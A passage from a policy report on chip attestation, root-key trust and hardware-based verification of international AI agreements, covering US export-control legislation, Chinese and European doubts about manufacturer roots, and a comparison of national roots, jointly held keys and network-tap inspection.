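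In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group that includes NVIDIA, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA told him in technical discussions that it could meet the requirements. According to Newsroom America, the company put nothing in writing and did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation.

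By 11 November 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the Act in the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act was not yet law because Congress still had to pass the package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

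*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) connects the push to reports that US officials suspected a former executive of Megaspeed, a major NVIDIA customer, of working for Chinese intelligence and having a close relationship with NVIDIA's chief executive. China called the espionage allegations unfounded. Whether or not they are true, a manufacturer's own government may also have doubts about it.

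### China's questions about the H20

The proposals for location tracking have already made the Chinese government more suspicious of NVIDIA's chips. On 31 July 2025, the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over alleged back doors in the H20, a less powerful AI chip that NVIDIA designed to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited the American proposals and claims by US experts that NVIDIA's technology for locating and shutting down chips was mature. It published no technical evidence of a back door.

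NVIDIA denied the allegation. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips do not and should not have back doors, kill switches or spyware. He argued that hidden controls would help hackers. He cited the Clipper chip, a US government project of the 1990s that gave officials a way into encrypted phone calls and turned out to have security flaws.

Attestation cannot settle this dispute, because NVIDIA's root key certifies the keys that would sign the evidence, and a hidden circuit would not change the firmware's hash. Even if NVIDIA is telling the truth, it could convince a sceptical regulator only by disclosing much of its chip design and letting the regulator compare it with chips from ordinary deliveries. NVIDIA would still have the authority to sign new firmware after that.

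A mandatory tracking function could make NVIDIA's position in China more difficult. The company could still truthfully deny that its chips have secret functions, but they would have a publicly known function that serves a foreign government.

### European doubts about sovereignty

European governments have a milder version of the problem. They are US allies, but many want cloud services that US authorities cannot reach. Cloud companies have promoted confidential computing as a solution because it keeps data secret from the operator.

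The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, lists the manufacturer, its supply chain and anyone powerful enough to coerce them as possible attackers. It explains that confidential computing assumes an honest manufacturer and so offers no defence against this group, which includes states. ANSSI concludes that the technology alone does not meet the relevant section of SecNumCloud, the French standard for trusted cloud services. It also found that none of the main processor platforms had been evaluated under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products.

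The German data protection authorities similarly say in DSK's *Confidential Cloud Computing* (2025) that confidential computing does not have its promised effect if the customer distrusts the assurances of the manufacturer or operator, or if the operator has to give a third party physical access or hand over keys. Switzerland's cybersecurity centre, NCSC, also says that customers must in practice trust the hardware supplier. SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* mentions in passing that Germany's information security agency, the BSI, has doubts too, but it relies on another outlet's report.

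ANSSI and DSK still recommend confidential computing as an additional layer of protection. It makes attacks by other customers and individual administrators harder, and those are more common worries than a forged certificate from Intel.

Sardar (2026) goes further in *Confidential Computing and Digital Sovereignty*, calling European sovereignty "broken" because Europeans have to trust chip makers elsewhere. He says the same of US sovereignty, because an attacker could relay a connection to a machine anywhere in the world. He was seeking support for a new research group, and he does not develop either claim in his slides.

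The boldest legal claim is in Techzine's *Europe's sovereign cloud has a blind spot*, which argues that a 2024 US surveillance law, RISAA, obliges manufacturers such as Intel and AMD to give intelligence agencies access, and that SecNumCloud does not certify the processor. The first part is less certain, because the law extends to service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, and a company that has sold a processor may have no such access. Much of the article's technical evidence concerns remote management of Intel business computers, but the AMD component it criticises is the security processor, which also signs attestation reports.

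### Hygon and other national roots

China has a working alternative to an American root. In 2016, AMD licensed the design of its first EPYC generation to joint ventures with Chinese partners, and the Chinese company Hygon sells processors based on it. Their version of AMD's protected virtual machines is called China Secure Virtualization (CSV). Hygon's own root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the chip keys. The processors use China's national standards for signatures and hashes, SM2 and SM3.

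A Chinese bank that pins Hygon's root no longer needs AMD's certificates, and AMD cannot revoke its machines. Changing the root does not remove any weakness in the design Hygon licensed from AMD. Researchers extracted the chip keys of AMD's first EPYC generation in 2019, so a customer would want to know what Hygon has changed since. The United States put Hygon on its trade blacklist in June 2019, and AMD said it would not license newer designs to the venture.

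A foreign inspector has no more reason to trust Hygon's root key than a Chinese inspector has to trust AMD's, because the company that could certify a false key is under Chinese authority instead of American.

Europe could also have its own root, because companies that license Arm's CCA provide the root for their chips. But a European root would not make the whole supply chain European. For example, the French company SiPearl designs Arm-based server processors but has them made in Taiwan.

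### Three arrangements compared

States that distrust each other could each rely on their own root key, jointly hold a single one, or check compliance without any secret in the AI chip.

| Arrangement | Who could forge evidence | Who could refuse or block | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side's own root | The root's holder, or whoever extracts a chip key | Each holder, for the chips under its root | A national chip industry, or certification of imported chips |
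| Jointly held root | Both states together, or whoever extracts or copies a chip key | Either state alone | New chips, joint supervision of factories and years of development |
| Inspection and network measurements | The inspected state, if it deceives the instruments | The inspected state, by excluding inspectors or damaging devices | Instruments, inspectors and separate computers for analysis |

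#### Each side's own root

National roots protect a state from foreign revocation, but they help an agreement only if the inspecting state certifies the chips in the other state's data centres. If China certifies the chips in its own data centres, the Chinese government can forge the evidence that American inspectors receive. With American certification, China could forge evidence only by extracting a key, though its control of the data centres would make that easier.

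This works fairly well for the United States as long as China uses American chips. An equal arrangement would require the United States to let China certify chips in American data centres and to accept that China could stop certifying them. Under the Open Compute Project's draft, a state could certify a chip it did not make, but it would need to examine the chip first.

#### A jointly held root

With threshold signing, two states could each hold a share of one root key, so that neither could certify a chip alone. The intermediate keys and the firmware-signing key would need the same protection. Threshold signing would not remove the risk that the factory copies secrets.

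When both states must sign, either one can block any signature. If researchers find a serious flaw and the manufacturer writes a patch, one state might refuse to sign it until the other makes a concession on trade, leaving all the chips vulnerable in the meantime. Adding a neutral organisation as a third key holder and requiring any two of the three to sign would stop one state from blocking a signature alone. But the organisation and one state could then deceive the other state by certifying a false chip.

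Replacing a joint root key would require cooperation between states that may be in a crisis. They could generate a successor key at the start and have verifiers store its public key, as most DNS resolvers did before the 2026 root key change. They would also need rules for when a state withdraws, because its machines could still have valid certificates for years.

#### Inspection and network measurements

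A network tap is a device that copies some of the data passing between servers or chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that states install taps in each other's data centres and compare random samples with the work the operator has declared. Newer versions of FlexHEG also use taps. Inspectors could rerun random parts of a training run to check that they get nearly the same result, and power meters could reveal undeclared computation. Taps and meters can work with existing AI chips, even ones with insecure attestation.

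The instruments need protection from both sides. The RAND researchers suggest a simple, open design that both states examine and use. The inspected state would scan the instruments for hidden functions and keep them offline so they could not leak its models. The inspecting state would seal them and open a random sample at each visit.

For the analysis, the inspecting state could supply a small group of computers while the inspected state controls the room and what leaves it. Taps and analysis computers may still sign their records with keys, but the inspecting state can buy these ordinary devices from suppliers it trusts, so their root keys do not have to be NVIDIA's or Intel's.

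Much of this is untested. Researchers still need a reliable way to tell from network data whether a cluster ran only the declared work. A state may also be able to fake the records of a training run well enough to pass a partial rerun. The strongest taps would require new hardware around the chips, which someone would have to make and install across thousands of machines.

Taps also cannot find undeclared data centres. The RAND researchers would look for those by tracking chips from the factory to their destruction and through whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence services. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, so states could start them before any of the hardware is ready. How much they reveal depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.
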